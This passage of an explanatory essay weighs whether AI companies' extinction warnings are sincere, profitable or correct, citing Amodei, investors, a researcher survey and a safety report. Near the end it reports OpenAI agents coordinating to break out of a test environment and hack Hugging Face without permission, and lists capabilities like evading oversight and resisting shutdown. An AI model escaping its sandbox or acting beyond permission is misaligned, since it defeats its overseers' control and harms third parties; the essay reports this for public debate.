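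Alexander's argument about the executives relied on dates. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in the technology industry, so he can't have invented the fear to sell a product. A 62-page record of that conversation survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety and worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect it. He wanted them to cooperate, and he asked for roughly the same thing in 2026.

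A sincere, long-held belief can still become more convenient. The record from 2013 shows where Amodei's concern came from, but not why he published an essay in a particular month or how his company's interests affected the wording. Alexander's own material includes an example from 2017, when Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body something like NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to another question: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembered this correctly, fear motivated one person at the meeting and commercial ambition another, so there may be no single answer to whether "the company" was sincere.

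Newport allowed that the companies might actually believe their systems could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, but he still thought "doom trolling" was morally indefensible. One might add that companies that really expect such a disaster have more to explain about why they are building these systems than companies that are exaggerating.

### Customers, investors and regulators

The claim that fear attracts customers was more plausible in 2023, when most firms had barely used a chatbot. By 2026 a firm could find out whether a model could do its accounts by testing it on some of them, and would learn very little from a forecast about the end of the decade.

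The cynics' argument is stronger when applied to investors. Investors pay for future earnings, and a warning that a company may soon build something cleverer than any human is also a forecast of enormous capability. In his remark about the valuation, Coxon assumed that such talk could raise it. The loss of his shares isn't evidence against this, because Anthropic could profit from his warning even though it cost him a fortune. A rising valuation wouldn't prove the cynics right either, because the companies' products were improving throughout this period and investors had good reason to pay more anyway.

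The drawbacks of the September warnings are easier to see. An Anthropic employee told an audience of millions that the company did not know how to control what it was trying to build, and politicians were demanding new rules. A company would not normally choose either as advertising. This gives some support to Alexander's third argument, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", at least if they were deliberate campaigns. Companies can still benefit from things they did not plan, and good business may follow bad publicity within a month.

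Amodei's proposal to pace development together is harder to classify. If the leading laboratories agreed to slow down, Anthropic would give up some growth, but the agreement could also preserve the leaders' advantage over other firms. Until rivals agree, however, a company gives up almost nothing by offering to slow down. Newport had made the same observation about Anthropic's report in June. One could learn more from the details of any agreement, such as whether newcomers could join on equal terms and whether the outside observers could publish what they found.

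### The danger itself

The warnings could be sincere and profitable and still be wrong. Alexander's best evidence that the fear is more than company messaging is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

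These figures are strong evidence against the idea that the industry made up the danger and everyone else repeated it. Prospect magazine had made nearly that claim when it introduced Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Alexander went too far when he concluded that people at AI companies are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, because the survey results he gave do not compare the two groups. Some of the people he cited as independent were also less independent than he suggested. Hinton had worked at Google until 2023, and Christiano, whom Alexander listed among those who had left the companies, had announced five weeks earlier that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit.

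Opinion surveys are a poor way to measure a danger that has no precedent. Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". He was talking about his own side's estimates, but the remark applies equally to people who are sure the risk is close to zero.

The evidence about what current systems can do is firmer. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios explained that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

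OpenAI's agents had meanwhile done at least one thing on that list. Thompson described how they coordinated to break out of a test environment and, without permission, hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They were much worse at hiding what they did. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, often spelling out their reasoning, so people could reconstruct the episode afterwards.

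Some writers accept that AI systems are powerful but worry more about their owners. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) was less afraid of AI wiping out humanity than of people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Better control over AI would not remove that fear, because a system that reliably follows instructions would also follow an oppressor's.
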